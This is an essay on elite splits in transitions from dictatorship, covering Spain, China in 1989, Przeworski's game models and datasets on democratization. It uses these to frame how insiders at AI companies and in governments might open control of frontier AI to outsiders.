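# Divisions inside AI developers and governments, compared with softliners and hardliners in political transitions

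## Softliners and hardliners in transitions from dictatorship

Political scientists call the interval between one political regime and the next a transition. Huntington's *How Countries Democratize* counts over thirty countries that moved from authoritarian to democratic government between 1974 and 1990, first in southern Europe and Latin America and later in parts of Asia and the communist bloc. In 1986, the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell and his American colleague Philippe Schmitter argued that every transition begins as the direct or indirect consequence of important divisions inside the authoritarian regime. On this account, crowds, strikes and foreign pressure can matter, but largely through their effect on the people in power. O'Donnell called those willing to open the system softliners (*blandos*) and those who were not hardliners (*duros*).

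Scholars developed the terms "softliner" and "hardliner" with juntas and one-party states in mind, but the terms may also help in thinking about AI. A small number of companies and governments control the most capable AI systems. People inside them disagree about how much say outsiders should have, and it is unclear whether such disagreements ever shift control to anyone else. The comparison is an analogy, so its usefulness depends on the political cases behind it.

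The 1986 claim came from a research project at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington that began while most of the dictatorships it studied were still in power. Biekart (2015), in *Guillermo O’Donnell’s ‘Thoughtful Wishing’ about Democracy and Regime Change*, reports that the organisers had few cases and little literature to draw on, and that they openly hoped the regimes would fall. "We were writing politics, not just an academic treatise," O'Donnell said later. Abraham Lowenthal, who first coordinated the project, admits to the same bias in his foreword to the Spanish edition, O’Donnell and Schmitter (2010), *Transiciones desde un gobierno autoritario*. The researchers were looking for divisions inside dictatorships and had a reason to want to find them, though that does not make the claim false. Critics complained early on that the empirical foundation was thin.

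### The terms

O'Donnell and Schmitter's hardliners believe that authoritarian rule can and should continue. In the passage that Biekart reproduces, softliners start out much like everyone else in the regime and may be just as ready to use repression. They change as they realize that the regime will soon need some kind of electoral legitimacy and cannot wait too long before allowing certain freedoms. So a softliner need not be a democrat. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, a review of the Latin American debate, found few true democrats among the leaders who started such openings. Most wanted to loosen the system while staying in charge.

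The ruling group is the set of people whose joint support keeps a regime, company or agency under its present control. A softliner is a member of that group who is willing to open the system to outsiders, at least in part. A hardliner is a member who wants to keep control within the group and will accept financial loss, damage to their reputation or bloodshed to do so.

Openings also differ in depth. Under liberalization, rulers grant rights or consultation but keep the final decision, as when a junta lets newspapers criticise its ministers but can still close the newspapers. Under power-sharing, people outside the ruling group gain decision-making power or a veto that the rulers cannot take back alone, as when a junta needs an opposition party's votes to pass its budget. Mainwaring draws a similar line between liberalization, which happens within an authoritarian regime, and democratization,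 which moves toward a different regime. Power-sharing requires less than democratization, since a veto can exist without free elections. A pact is a negotiated agreement in which rulers give up some control in return for guarantees.

Ruling groups split for several reasons, not all of which concern freedom. A familiar reason is failure, as when a lost war or a wrecked economy sets the members of a government against each other. Success can also divide them, because rulers who feel secure may conclude that an opening would carry little risk and bring them legitimacy at home and abroad. Mainwaring adds a possibility that tends to be overlooked in the 1986 thesis. Nationalists in a regime may quarrel with its free-market ministers while both sides are content with dictatorship. The quarrel weakens the government, the opposition mobilizes, and some insiders begin to favor liberalization only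 after that. He thinks this is roughly what happened in Argentina between 1969 and 1973. In such a case, softliners emerge because the regime is already decaying.

Rulers also misjudge the transitions they start, because they tend to mistake the silence of people they have repressed for consent. Mainwaring cites the Bolivian president Hugo Banzer, who began an electoral transition in November 1977 without feeling defeated, and Argentina's General Lanusse, who eventually conceded nearly everything he had hoped to block.

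### Spain, 1976–77

Francisco Franco's dictatorship continued for more than a year after he died on 20 November 1975. His heir, King Juan Carlos I, took over a parliament (the Cortes) with no opposition parties and a set of constitutional texts called the Fundamental Laws. Regime officials, senior officers and veterans of Franco's political movement, whom Spaniards nicknamed "the bunker", wanted to keep the system. Part of the opposition had united in the Junta Democrática and wanted to abolish it entirely. Other opponents feared what the army might do and preferred to settle for concessions.

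Insiders with strong credentials in the regime devised Spain's way out of dictatorship. Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, who became president of the Cortes in December 1975, had been a minister and deputy prime minister under Franco and had taught Juan Carlos politics since 1960. The prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, had also made his career inside the regime. Their Political Reform Law created a two-chamber parliament with a lower house chosen in open elections. They framed it as another of the regime's Fundamental Laws, so that they could replace the dictatorship's constitution through its own legal procedures. Fernando Suárez González, Franco's last labour minister, presented the bill to the Cortes.

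On 18 November 1976 the Cortes voted for its own replacement, passing the law by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions. Voters approved it in a December referendum, with 97 per cent of valid votes in favour and a turnout of 78 per cent. On 15 June 1977 Spain held its first democratic elections since 1936.

One reason 425 members of a dictator's parliament would do this is that rulers who call elections usually expect to win them, which fits a pattern Mainwaring found elsewhere. Suárez did win, and stayed on as prime minister. The king had 41 of the 248 senators to appoint, and two weeks before the vote he made Fernández-Miranda a duke. Schmitter made the point more generally in *Speculations about the Prospective Demise of Authoritarian Regimes and Its Possible Consequences*, an early paper for the Wilson Center project. He argued that people who profit from a regime without being responsible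 for its policies are a real if ambiguous danger to it. They are few, have resources, and may act together against the regime if they feel sure enough of keeping what they already have.

Insiders no longer had full control over lawmaking, though. Suárez's party won 165 of the 350 seats in the lower house, eleven short of a majority, so he now needed votes from outside his own party to pass a law. The Socialists won 118 seats and the Communists 20. Spain crossed from liberalization into power-sharing at about this point. The new parliament later approved a constitution, which voters ratified in December 1978.

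### China, 1989

In the spring of 1989, students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The five members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's highest body, disagreed about how to respond. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, wanted to ease tensions with the protesters, and Hu Qili, another member, sympathised with the students. Li Peng, the premier, opposed Zhao and Hu. By any ordinary reading, this was a split at the top of a dictatorship, with the formal head of the ruling party among the softliners.

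Zhao had less power than his title suggested. Deng Xiaoping had left the Standing Committee but still chaired the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, and Zhao was only its first vice-chairman. At a meeting in Deng's home on 17 May, Zhao argued for conciliation, but Deng decided on martial law. Troops moved on Beijing within days and retook the square in early June. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 218 to about 2,600.

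The party removed Zhao on 24 June, and Hu Qili lost his seat on the Standing Committee too. It expelled Bao Tong, Zhao's policy secretary and the director of its office of political reform. In the eighteen-month campaign that followed, it put at least four million members, a tenth of the total, under some form of investigation. Zhao lived under house arrest until his death in 2005, and during that time he secretly taped his account of these events. The split left the system more closed than before, and the people who might have tried again to open it were out of office.

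Not everyone would call this a split. Way (2011) lists China in 1989 among the communist regimes that survived mass protest because their elites stayed cohesive. That is consistent with the quarrel in the Standing Committee if the elites that count are the people who can send in soldiers or refuse to, since they mostly held together. The disagreement matters because the 1986 thesis, that transitions begin with important divisions, is true by definition if a division counts as important only when the softliners get their way. The thesis has content only if cases like Zhao's, where the softliners lost, also count as important divisions.

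Splits between softliners and hardliners made a transition possible in both Spain and China, but Spain became a democracy while China remained authoritarian. O'Donnell and Schmitter insisted that a transition could as easily lead back to authoritarian rule, or to something in between, and they coined the terms *dictablanda* for a liberalized autocracy and *democradura* for a limited democracy. In *Reflections on ‘Transitology’*, written more than twenty-five years later, Schmitter still describes a return to some form of autocracy as historically the most likely result of an attempted transition. He then notes with some surprise that none of the countries in the original project had suffered a sudden relapse.

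Spain and China differed in which offices the softliners held, though two cases are too few to show whether this explains the different outcomes. In Spain the softliners held the throne, the premiership and the chair of parliament, so the hardliners had to stop a legal process that was already under way. In China the softliner held the top party post, but someone else held the army. Statistical evidence is needed to tell how far such patterns generalise, and Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, concluded that few of the claims in this literature hold generally.

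### Why softliners need a partner outside

The other contrast is in the opposition. Spain had parties that could bargain, run for office and persuade their followers to accept the result. The Beijing protesters' organizations were all new, including a students' federation, a workers' federation and a headquarters on the square, and it is doubtful that any of them could have promised Deng that the crowd would go home. Zhao was offering conciliation to a movement that nobody fully controlled, and he did not fully control the government himself.

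O'Donnell divides the opposition as well as the regime. Moderates will negotiate with the rulers, while maximalists, whom other writers call radicals, refuse to. Opportunists are mostly former supporters of the regime who turn against it late, hoping to gain something. Przeworski, in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, describes hardliners and maximalists as insensitive to risk and softliners and moderates as averse to it, which helps explain why the two cautious groups end up talking to each other.

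Softliners and opposition moderates have something fairly concrete to exchange. The moderates refrain from threatening the rulers' vital interests, and in return the rulers allow political competition, according to the *Mediterranean Yearbook 2014* from the research institute IEMed. Softliners can then answer hardliners who ask what will happen to all of them after an opening, and the moderates have a gain to show followers who suspect a sell-out. Violence or maximal demands from protesters strengthen the hardliners by confirming their predictions. According to a study cited by Mainwaring, the maximalist strategy of part of the Chilean opposition helped block a transition there until 1988.

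An outside ally also protects softliners from their own colleagues, because civilian support makes it harder for officers who oppose an opening to stage a coup. But Mainwaring points out that civilians gain influence each time they help. Softliners can also use the threat of a coup in bargaining, by telling the opposition to accept the present offer or deal with the generals. Once talks begin, granting one demand tends to lead to another, and an opening that softliners meant to keep small becomes hard to contain.

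The two founders, Schmitter and O'Donnell, disagreed about how much of this push has to come from below. Schmitter gave mass mobilization a limited role and stressed bargaining among elites. In Biekart's account, O'Donnell thought mobilization pushes an opening further than softliners want. Spain and China do not settle the question, but O'Donnell's view makes sense because softliners want to keep the final decision. Without pressure from below, they have a strong reason to stop at liberalization.

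Even when pacts work, the guarantees that make a new regime durable also limit what it can change. Negotiators typically agree on how to run elections, what status the parties will have and what form the executive will take, and the old elite gets assurances on other matters. Schmitter concedes in his *Reflections* that the recent democratizations changed the distribution of power and property far less than earlier ones had. The privileged groups that had backed dictatorship found their interests at least as safe under elected governments, so they lost a major reason to bring it back.

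### The people who control frontier AI

A small group controls frontier AI, the most capable general models at any given time. Executives decide what a company trains, when it releases a model and what it tells the public. Boards can dismiss the executives, at least formally. Large investors supply the capital for the next model and can withhold it. Governments can license, buy, restrict or ban these models, though their security services and civilian agencies sometimes want different things.

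Unlike a junta, AI companies operate under law, many of the governments answer to voters, and an unhappy employee can resign without fear of arrest. But as in the cases above, a limited number of people make decisions with very wide effects, and most of those affected have no veto. Some insiders, meaning the employees, directors and officials of the organizations that control these systems, would like to change that. The question is whether they can force the people in charge to share control with anyone outside, or whether their revolts only decide which insiders hold it.

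## When members of a ruling group break ranks

Members of a ruling group break ranks when they act openly against the leadership's position, by vote, letter, disclosure or resignation. An official who wants to open up a dictatorship has to decide whether to take that risk. Colleagues who agree with her in private may still vote against her, and if too few join her, she will probably lose her post or face something worse. Whether insiders can force a leadership to share control depends first on when a single insider will take this risk.

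Adam Przeworski, a Polish political scientist, tried to answer this question in his paper for the Wilson Center project. He later asked why rulers ever start a political opening that costs them their power. He treated both questions as games, situations in which a person's best choice depends on what other people choose. The models are simple enough to solve by hand, so their weak points are easy to find.

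### One member's choice

Przeworski argues that what a member of the ruling group gets by joining a move toward liberalization depends on how many others join. Let k be the smallest number of people needed for the move to succeed. If she joins and at least k − 1 others do too, she is on the winning side and can expect a reward. If fewer join, the move fails and she suffers for it. If she stays loyal, she keeps her share of power if the move fails, but ends up on the losing side if it succeeds.

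| | The move succeeds | The move fails |
|---|---|---|
| She joins | W = 6 | F = −10 |
| She stays loyal | L = −2 | S = 4 |

The numbers are only an illustration. Przeworski assigned none, and in his diagram each payoff also varies with the number of people who move.

Let p be the probability that the move succeeds, and suppose for now that her own choice does not affect it. Joining is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average, and staying loyal is worth pL + (1 − p)S. Joining is better when

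p > (S − F) / ((S − F) + (W − L))

S − F is what she loses by joining a revolt that fails, and W − L is what she gains by joining one that succeeds. In the table these are 14 and 8, so the threshold is 14/22. She stays loyal until she thinks the revolt has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding.

The threshold depends on the penalties. If a failed revolt would get her demoted rather than imprisoned, F might be −2, and she would join at 0.43. An amnesty for people who stayed loyal would raise the threshold. If it raised L from −2 to 4, making loyalty safe whichever side wins, the threshold would be 0.88. The amnesty gives hardliners less reason to fight to the end, but it also gives undecided members less reason to join the revolt quickly.

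The threshold doesn't depend on whether she wants the system to open. Suppose she values an open system at 5 extra points. She gets those points whenever the move succeeds, even if she took no part, so W and L both rise by 5 and the gap between them is still 8. Officials who secretly want reform can therefore behave exactly as loyalists do. Przeworski concluded that people's interests can stay stable through a whole transition and still be a poor guide to what they do, because expectations of success shift so fast.

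Some people with a guilty conscience get satisfaction from having acted even when they fail. Unlike a preference about the result, this satisfaction adds to both W and F and leaves L and S unchanged. A bonus of 4 lowers the threshold to 0.45, and with a bonus of more than 14 she would move without any allies. Przeworski calls such people insensitive to risk. In *Strategic Choice Models of Political Change in Latin America*, Collier and Norden (1991) treat his model as distinctive because he sorts people mainly by how much the odds affect them, while the other models they review sort people mainly by what they want.

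### Signals and cascades

People's payoffs differ, so their thresholds for protesting differ too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a general model of crowds on this idea, and *Democratization of Eastern Europe* (Hermansson 1992) later applied it to the demonstrations of 1989. In this model, each citizen will protest once a certain share of the others are protesting. A few dissidents will protest even if no one else does, and some loyalists will never join. Most people are somewhere in between, and a slight change in the distribution of their thresholds can turn a small protest into an enormous one.

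The same thing can happen in a group of ten. Suppose that the first member will break ranks alone, the second will follow once one person has moved, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten break ranks. If the second member is a little more cautious and waits for two others, the first member moves and nobody follows. An observer would see a collapsing regime in the first case and a united regime with a single eccentric in the second, although nine of the ten people are the same. The tipping point is the number of people breaking ranks above which joining them is better for a member than staying loyal. In this group every member has a different tipping point, and the revolt can stall at any of them.

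Relying on press reports, Hermansson suggested that this might explain why the crowds in Leipzig and on Prague's Wenceslas Square grew with each demonstration, which surprised many of the protesters. His explanation concerns crowds, whereas officials in a ruling group know each other and can talk in private. They may therefore be able to coordinate without waiting to see who goes first, provided they trust each other not to report the conversation.

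Przeworski proposed that several events scholars usually list as causes of transitions work as signals that change people's estimate of p. Examples are a founding leader dying without an heir, an approaching economic crisis, and foreign governments pressing hard for reform. Each event gives every member reason to expect that somebody will move soon, which makes it dangerous to be left behind. Other signals are just rumours that someone is about to act. Mass discontent is a signal only if it is visible, since people who despise the government privately do not change anyone's estimate of p.

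Geddes, in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years*, found strong evidence that regime transitions of all kinds are more likely during economic downturns. That fits Przeworski's view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a government with less money can pay fewer supporters. Transitions are also hard to predict, as they should be if signals and rumours matter as much as Przeworski thought. In *Democratization Revisited*, a talk published by the Social Science Research Council, he describes trying to predict the 49 collapses of dictatorships between 1950 and 1990 from statistics. Income per head predicted none of them, and adding every economic, political and cultural variable he could find raised the number to two. This is weak support for his view, because many other theories could also be consistent with this failure to predict.

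Later modelers also emphasized beliefs. In *Dynamics of Political Systems*, Buchheim and Ulbricht (2016) give the central role to what outsiders believe about a regime's vulnerability. In their model, transitions become less likely as a regime matures, and long quiet periods alternate with rapid runs of revolts, counter-revolts and reforms.

Leaders and rebels both have reason to manage these expectations. Collier and Norden point out that political leaders can change how much people stand to lose by joining a revolt. They can also change how much people think they stand to lose, often through deliberate deception. Officers in Latin America had too often suffered little for joining military coups, so O'Donnell advised new democracies to make the penalties heavy and make sure officers knew about them. A leadership that fears an opening can do much the same by punishing the first defector in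 public and keeping the others from finding out how many of them agree.

### What the formula leaves out

The threshold of 0.64 assumes that one person's choice does not affect the result. This is reasonable for an employee among hundreds but poor for a member of a committee of five. Let q be the chance that her joining decides the outcome, and let p now be the chance of success without her. Joining gains an extra q(W − F), or 16q with these numbers, so a q of 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.56. Her opinion of the system also matters again, because she sometimes decides whether the system opens. Convictions should therefore matter more on a small board than in a mass petition. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, both a small board and a large staff faced this choice in November 2023.

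Counting members of a ruling group can also mislead, because some have more power than others. Collier and Norden single out business owners and the military, the latter because "they have guns, and a history of using them." In Beijing in 1989, Deng Xiaoping's control of the army mattered more than the softliners' two seats on the Standing Committee. So k is probably better understood as a set of particular people whose cooperation the move needs. Some of them need only stand aside. Collier and Norden suggest that passive acceptance from the military may be enough, but that reformers have to avoid its active opposition.

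The formula also does not explain where the revolt comes from. Przeworski wrote that a regime does not collapse until someone has organized an alternative that gives isolated individuals a real choice. Before then, the chance of success is close to zero, so nobody who cares about the odds will act. The model explains well why governments that almost nobody likes survive for so long. It is less helpful in identifying who will organize the alternative, since that person has to start when, according to the formula, acting is not worthwhile.

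### Seeking support outside

Przeworski argued that a regime begins to crack when some of its members seek political support outside the ruling group, among people the regime has kept out of politics. He called this the first critical threshold in a transition to democracy. The tipping formula suggests why a losing faction would seek outside support. Softliners who have too few allies inside the group can keep trying to win over colleagues, or they can bring in a party, union or foreign government whose backing makes them more likely to succeed with the insiders they already have.

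If nobody inside makes that appeal, opponents face a united government and force decides the outcome. Around 1980, Przeworski wrote that this was why most dictatorships he knew of had fallen only in a foreign or civil war. Chile and Poland soon followed Spain in leaving dictatorship without a war, which weakened the observation. His reasoning may still hold, because the rulers in those countries did end up dealing with people outside the ruling group.

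Softliners cannot fully choose whom they mobilize. Przeworski noted that once some insiders signal that they want help, popular mobilization often follows and spreads well beyond the partners they had in mind.

None of these works is about companies, but the distinction is useful there too. If two factions at an AI developer compete only for the support of directors and investors, the winner will run the same closed organization. If one of them takes the dispute to regulators, courts or the public, people outside the company have a chance to ask for something in return.

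### The opening game

Softliners have to guess whether outsiders will accept an invitation on the rulers' terms or use it to demand more. Przeworski analysed this problem in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), and it is now a textbook exercise. In *Foundations of Comparative Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2019) apply a strategic theory of top-down transitions to Poland.

In the usual version, softliners move first and either do nothing or open the system a little. If they open it, the opposition can enter the institutions they offer or organize independently. If it organizes independently, the softliners must repress it or concede democracy. Repression works if the opposition is weak and starts an insurgency if it is strong. Suppose softliners value the five possible outcomes as follows.

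| Outcome | How it comes about | Value to softliners |
|---|---|---|
| Broadened dictatorship | They open, the opposition enters | 5 |
| Status quo | They do nothing | 4 |
| Narrowed dictatorship | They open, the opposition organizes, repression works | 3 |
| Democracy | They open, the opposition organizes, they concede | 2 |
| Insurgency | They open, the opposition organizes, repression fails | 1 |

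These softliners want to co-opt or divide the opposition, and StudySmart's *Democratic Transitions*, a set of students' study notes, describes liberalization as an attempt to do this. The opposition prefers democracy to a broadened dictatorship, and prefers either to repression.

One solves such a game by starting from the last decision and working back. When everyone knows the opposition is weak, the softliners will repress it if it organizes, because repression is worth 3 to them and the alternative is worth 2. The opposition expects this, so it will enter the system if the softliners open it. The softliners expect that too, so they open the system and get a broadened dictatorship, worth 5.

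Now suppose everyone knows that the opposition is strong. If it organized, repression would bring an insurgency, worth 1 to the softliners, so they would concede democracy, worth 2. The opposition would therefore organize. The softliners expect this and do nothing, because the status quo is worth 4 to them. Whether the opposition is weak or strong, the country does not become a democracy. Przeworski reached the same result in the SSRC talk with a slightly simpler game: "if everybody knows everything, transition never occurs."

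Democracy becomes possible when the softliners are unsure whether the opposition is weak. Let w be the probability they give to its being weak. Opening the system is worth 5w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 3w, and keeping it closed is worth 4, so they open it when w is above 2/3. If the opposition turns out to be strong, they have to concede democracy. In this game democracy arrives only when softliners have misjudged their opponents, though the gamble may have been sensible. Softliners who correctly put w at 80 per cent will still lose control one time in five.

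Rulers who mistake silence for consent will overestimate w, and Przeworski collected examples of this. In June 1989, just before Poland's partly free elections, a reform communist assured him that the party would win more than half of the 100 seats in the new senate, but it won none. Augusto Pinochet in Chile still expected to win his plebiscite while officials were counting the votes, and Nicaragua's Sandinistas expected to win in 1990 until the last moment. Przeworski also thought that dictators overestimate their ability to close the system again once they have opened it. He called successful reversals rare and named Poland in 1957 and 1981 and the Dominican Republic in 1965. China in 1989 arguably belongs with them, so reversing an opening may be easier than he believed.

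Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, starts from the same puzzle of why rulers give way to democracy when they clearly lose by doing so. Mistakes are a natural explanation, but how much they explain depends on what one assumes about the people who open the system.

### How far to trust the result

The claim that democracy comes only by mistake depends on how the government ranks the outcomes. *Introduction to Game Theory*, a set of university lecture slides, shows this with a version modelled on Tiananmen Square. In the first case, the government prefers the status quo to a transition. It stays closed, even though both sides would prefer a broader dictatorship, because the crowd would use any opening to demand more. If the government instead prefers a transition to the status quo, it opens, the crowd organizes and democracy follows without anyone making a mistake. Softliners who prefer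 democracy to the present system can therefore bring it about knowingly. Mainwaring found few such leaders in Latin America, but rulers sometimes promote a democrat who has kept quiet about that preference.

The figure of 2/3 also depends on softliners learning the opposition's true strength before they choose between repression and concession. If they cannot, a weak opposition has a reason to organize anyway and pretend to be strong. Suppose that a strong opposition always organizes and a weak one bluffs just often enough that an organizing opposition is equally likely to be strong or weak. Repression then has an even chance of yielding 3 or 1, so it is worth 2 on average, the same as conceding. The opposition organizes with probability 2(1 − w), so opening is worth 6w − 1 overall, and softliners open only if w is above 5/6. Bluffing therefore makes softliners more reluctant to open, but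 if they do, even a weak opposition can sometimes get them to concede democracy.

The assumption that softliners act as one player and control the police throughout is harder to accept. Hardliners have no move in this game, but in reality they may carry out the crackdown themselves and remove the softliners too, as they did to Zhao Ziyang. A narrowed dictatorship is then worth much less than 3 to the softliners. If it is worth 0, they would concede even to a weak opposition, and a weak opposition that knows this will organize. The softliners then expect only 2 from an opening, so they keep the system closed. Softliners who would lose power in a crackdown cannot credibly threaten one, which makes them more hesitant to open the system. Hermansson suggests splitting the regime into hawks, doves and a middle group whose behaviour decides the outcome, which looks closer to the Chinese and Spanish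 cases.

Some rulers may also take the risk knowingly. In Slantchev and Matush (2019), *The Authoritarian Wager*, rulers who can repress all political action create despotic regimes, while those with a more moderate capacity to repress may choose to allow open contestation. On that view, an opening that ends badly for the rulers does not by itself prove that they misjudged the risk.

### Guarantees for people who give up control

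In his 1991 book, Przeworski divides regime and opposition much as O'Donnell did, but calls softliners reformers and maximalists radicals. According to Wikisum's *Democracy and the market*, an old set of anonymous graduate students' notes on the book's first chapter, he found two ways out of the impasse. Radicals can accept a limited democracy for now and pursue their other aims within it. Or moderates can come to fear the radicals more than they fear the reformers, and agree to undemocratic protections for the reformers, such as an army independent of civilian control.

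Both changes reduce what softliners lose under democracy. In the opening game, softliners value full democracy at 2 and the status quo at 4, so they will not knowingly choose full democracy. If they value a limited democracy with guarantees at more than 4, they will open the system even to an opposition they know to be strong. Moderates can also try to promise restraint before any opening. Using a related game, Hermansson finds that the regime and the opposition would both gain if the opposition could commit itself first, but he does not think such an agreement is very realistic.

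Guarantees are hard to rely on because softliners give up the power to enforce them. An elected majority can repeal a protection if repeal is easy enough. According to the Wikisum notes, the army knows this, so the more democratic the new system is, the greater the risk of an immediate coup. Przeworski had argued in his Wilson Center paper that party leaders may sincerely promise not to raise taxes on the rich, but they can change their minds, lose their posts or lose an election to a new party that made no such promise.

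Rulers have a commitment problem of their own. They can promise reforms during mass protests and abandon them once the protests end. In an influential model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a threatened elite extends the vote because the poor would not believe a lesser promise. This is another way rulers might give up control without having misjudged anything. Przeworski's argument concerns the opposition's unreliable promises instead, but actual negotiators usually have to worry that either side will break its word.

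Przeworski thought that the two sides could still make agreements about institutions, which change each group's chances without fixing the result. His example was Sweden between 1902 and 1907. Once conservatives saw that some extension of the vote was unavoidable, they held out for proportional representation, which they expected would keep the Liberals and Social Democrats from winning a majority. Bishop Gottfrid Billing, one of the conservatives, said he preferred a wider suffrage with stronger guarantees to a narrower suffrage with weaker ones.

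Hardliners may refuse even a bargain like that. Przeworski, who helped write an analysis of the 1965 Polish village council elections, recalled an experiment in which the authorities let voters reject official candidates at meetings before the vote and nominate others from the floor. The new candidates had almost the same party membership as the ones they replaced, and there was no sign of a movement against the regime. The party leadership still could not tolerate the procedure, even though the only thing it had lost that a guarantee could have protected was its certainty about who would win.

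The effect of a guarantee depends on what it protects. An army that keeps its pensions has secured an interest, and outsiders can still gain real power over everything else. If the army keeps the right to overrule the government, the rulers still hold the final decision and the opening is still only liberalization. This second kind of guarantee leaves outsiders with the least power, but softliners will often need to offer it to get hardliners' consent.

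## How often elite splits have led to shared power

Przeworski's models show when an insider might take a risk, but not how often such risks have benefited people outside the ruling group. Measuring that would ideally involve a list of every serious split inside a dictatorship and what followed. The main comparative studies instead list the countries that became more democratic and then look back for causes.

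These studies mostly leave out the splits that failed, which makes splits look more effective than they may be. Suppose that 40 countries become democracies and that 30 of them had a split at the top beforehand. The 1986 thesis that transitions begin with divisions in the regime would look well supported. But if dictatorships had 300 such splits over the same period, nine in ten did not lead to democracy. An insider deciding whether to break ranks needs to know how many splits failed.

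### Three outcomes

When the people who challenge a leadership win, the ruling group may replace its leader and change little else, liberalize while still making the final decisions, or share power with outsiders.

These outcomes are easy to confuse. General Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay infuriated his army colleagues by grooming his son Gustavo to succeed him, and in 1989 they ousted him. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016) uses two standard lists of transitions, which give different dates for Paraguay's. One list, by José Antonio Cheibub and colleagues, classes every country as either a democracy or a dictatorship and dates the transition to 1989. The other, Polity, scores countries from −10 to +10 and records a transition when the score reaches 6, which for Paraguay was in 1992.

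A reform can also look like power-sharing but be only liberalization, because the ruler can still revoke it alone. In 1875 the Ottoman reformer Midhat Pasha wanted to make ministers answer to an elected assembly, because the palace was using up the state's money. A new sultan enacted a constitution with a two-chamber parliament in 1876. The next year he banished Midhat, dissolved the parliament and suspended the constitution indefinitely.

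### Choices and mistakes

Treisman collected 316 episodes from 1800 to 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization. He dropped 46 that matched no identifiable reform and wrote a short history of each of the other 270, using more than 2,000 sources in all. He then rated, on a five-point scale, how confident he was that each of several explanations fitted.

Averaged over the eight definitions, rulers deliberately chose democracy in 23 per cent of the episodes. In 3 per cent, they lost power without making a clear mistake. In the other 74 per cent, at least one of their mistakes probably helped bring about democracy. This last share ranges from 67 to 85 per cent, depending on the definition.

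Treisman defines a mistake as a choice with a worse expected result than some other feasible choice, given the true odds. Under this definition, even a ruler who reasons perfectly can make a mistake if his information is false. One objection is that such choices are easy to find once a dictator has fallen. Treisman rejected about 7 per cent of the candidate mistakes because avoiding them might have required changing too much earlier history. A research assistant who had not seen his results also coded 14 random episodes from the same sources and agreed with him on 13. This suggests that other people can apply his rules, but it doesn't show that the rulers could have kept power.

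Several of the most common mistakes involved dividing the ruling group, so the 74 per cent figure does not necessarily count against the softliner thesis.

| What the leader or his colleagues did | Average share of democratizations |
|---|---|
| Alienated the army or security services | 26% |
| Used repression that backfired | 22% |
| Mishandled an election or referendum | 22% |
| Alienated civilian allies or divided insiders | 15% |
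| Gave power to a covert reformer or a weak defender of the regime | 8% |

The rows overlap because half of the episodes contain two or more mistakes. Spain belongs in the last row. Franco chose Juan Carlos as his heir and let Adolfo Suárez rise despite noticing that he was dangerously ambitious. The king and Suárez acted deliberately afterwards, but Treisman still counts Spain as democratization by mistake because Franco's errors came first. Whether the Spanish elite chose democracy or brought it about by mistake depends on whether "the elite" means Franco or his heirs.

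Democratization came about through bargains less often than through mistakes. The explanation closest to a pact, a "great compromise" between deadlocked groups, fits 16 per cent of episodes on average. In only about 5 per cent did one faction widen the vote to beat its rivals, as Britain's Liberals hoped to do in 1884. In up to 49 per cent, successors introduced the reforms after the previous rulers had been overthrown by force, so there was no softliner in office to make a deal.

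### Pressure from below

In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Haggard and Kaufman tested whether conflict between rich and poor drives transitions. They counted a transition as a case of "distributive conflict" only if disadvantaged groups, or organizations acting for them, threatened the rulers' hold on power with demands for redistribution, and the rising cost of repression was a plausible reason why the rulers compromised or left. Between 1980 and 2000, about 55 per cent of the transitions on Cheibub's list and 58 per cent of those on Polity's met both conditions, under coding rules that Haggard and Kaufman considered generous. The later dataset, which runs to 2008, gives 42 of 79 transitions on Cheibub's list and 36 of 73 on Polity's, roughly half of each.

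The categories don't separate elite splits from mass pressure, so the other half can't simply be credited to splits among elites. Czechoslovakia in 1989 counts as elite-led despite the crowds on Wenceslas Square, because mass protest counts as distributive conflict only if it is about redistribution. Poland in 1989 and Uruguay in 1985 count as distributive conflict, although Treisman lists both among the negotiated compromises. In both countries, pressure from below and bargaining at the top were parts of the same process.

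The elite-led cases are also more varied than the 1986 thesis implies. Haggard and colleagues sort 53 of them, taken from both lists, by who acted:

- In 15, rival elites ousted the incumbents and then began to open the system.
- In 18, the incumbents started the transition themselves.
- In 20, the incumbents began to respect constitutional limits or elections that they had put in place, as in Kenya in 2002.

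The 15 ousters are the clearest cases of an elite splitting, but they are the smallest group. More often, rulers yielded by following rules that had previously had little effect. But most of these cases appear only on Polity's list, and a stricter definition of democracy would probably exclude some of them.

Elite splits can also end democracies. Haggard and Kaufman tested other scholars' theories that returns to dictatorship come from conflict between elites and masses, and found that fewer than a third of the cases fit. More often, the conflict cut across classes or took place entirely within the elite, typically when part of the army staged a coup.

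Barbara Geddes argued in her 1999 review that a regime's type affects how easily it splits. Military officers tend to care more about keeping the army united than about staying in government, so when they disagree badly, both factions may prefer to return to the barracks. Members of a ruling party have nothing comparable to return to, and they usually keep their quarrels inside the party. A personal ruler's followers depend on him for their positions and mostly stay until he can no longer reward them. Geddes found that military regimes broke up soonest and single-party regimes lasted longest. In the dataset by Haggard and colleagues, one-party regimes account for six of the 18 transitions that incumbents started but only two of the 15 in which rivals ousted them. These counts fit her argument, but they don't give the rate at which party regimes open, because they exclude those that never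 did.

### Rival accounts

Other scholars put the main cause outside the ruling group. Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle argued in *Democratic Experiments in Africa* (1997) that the softliner story fits Latin America and southern Europe better than Africa. Many African presidents ruled through personal patronage. Popular protest tended to come first, and insiders then split over access to jobs and money more than over whether to open the political system. The coding by Haggard and colleagues partly supports this. Of the twelve African transitions between 1990 and 1994 on Cheibub's list, they attribute seven to distributive conflict, including Benin, Mali and Malawi.

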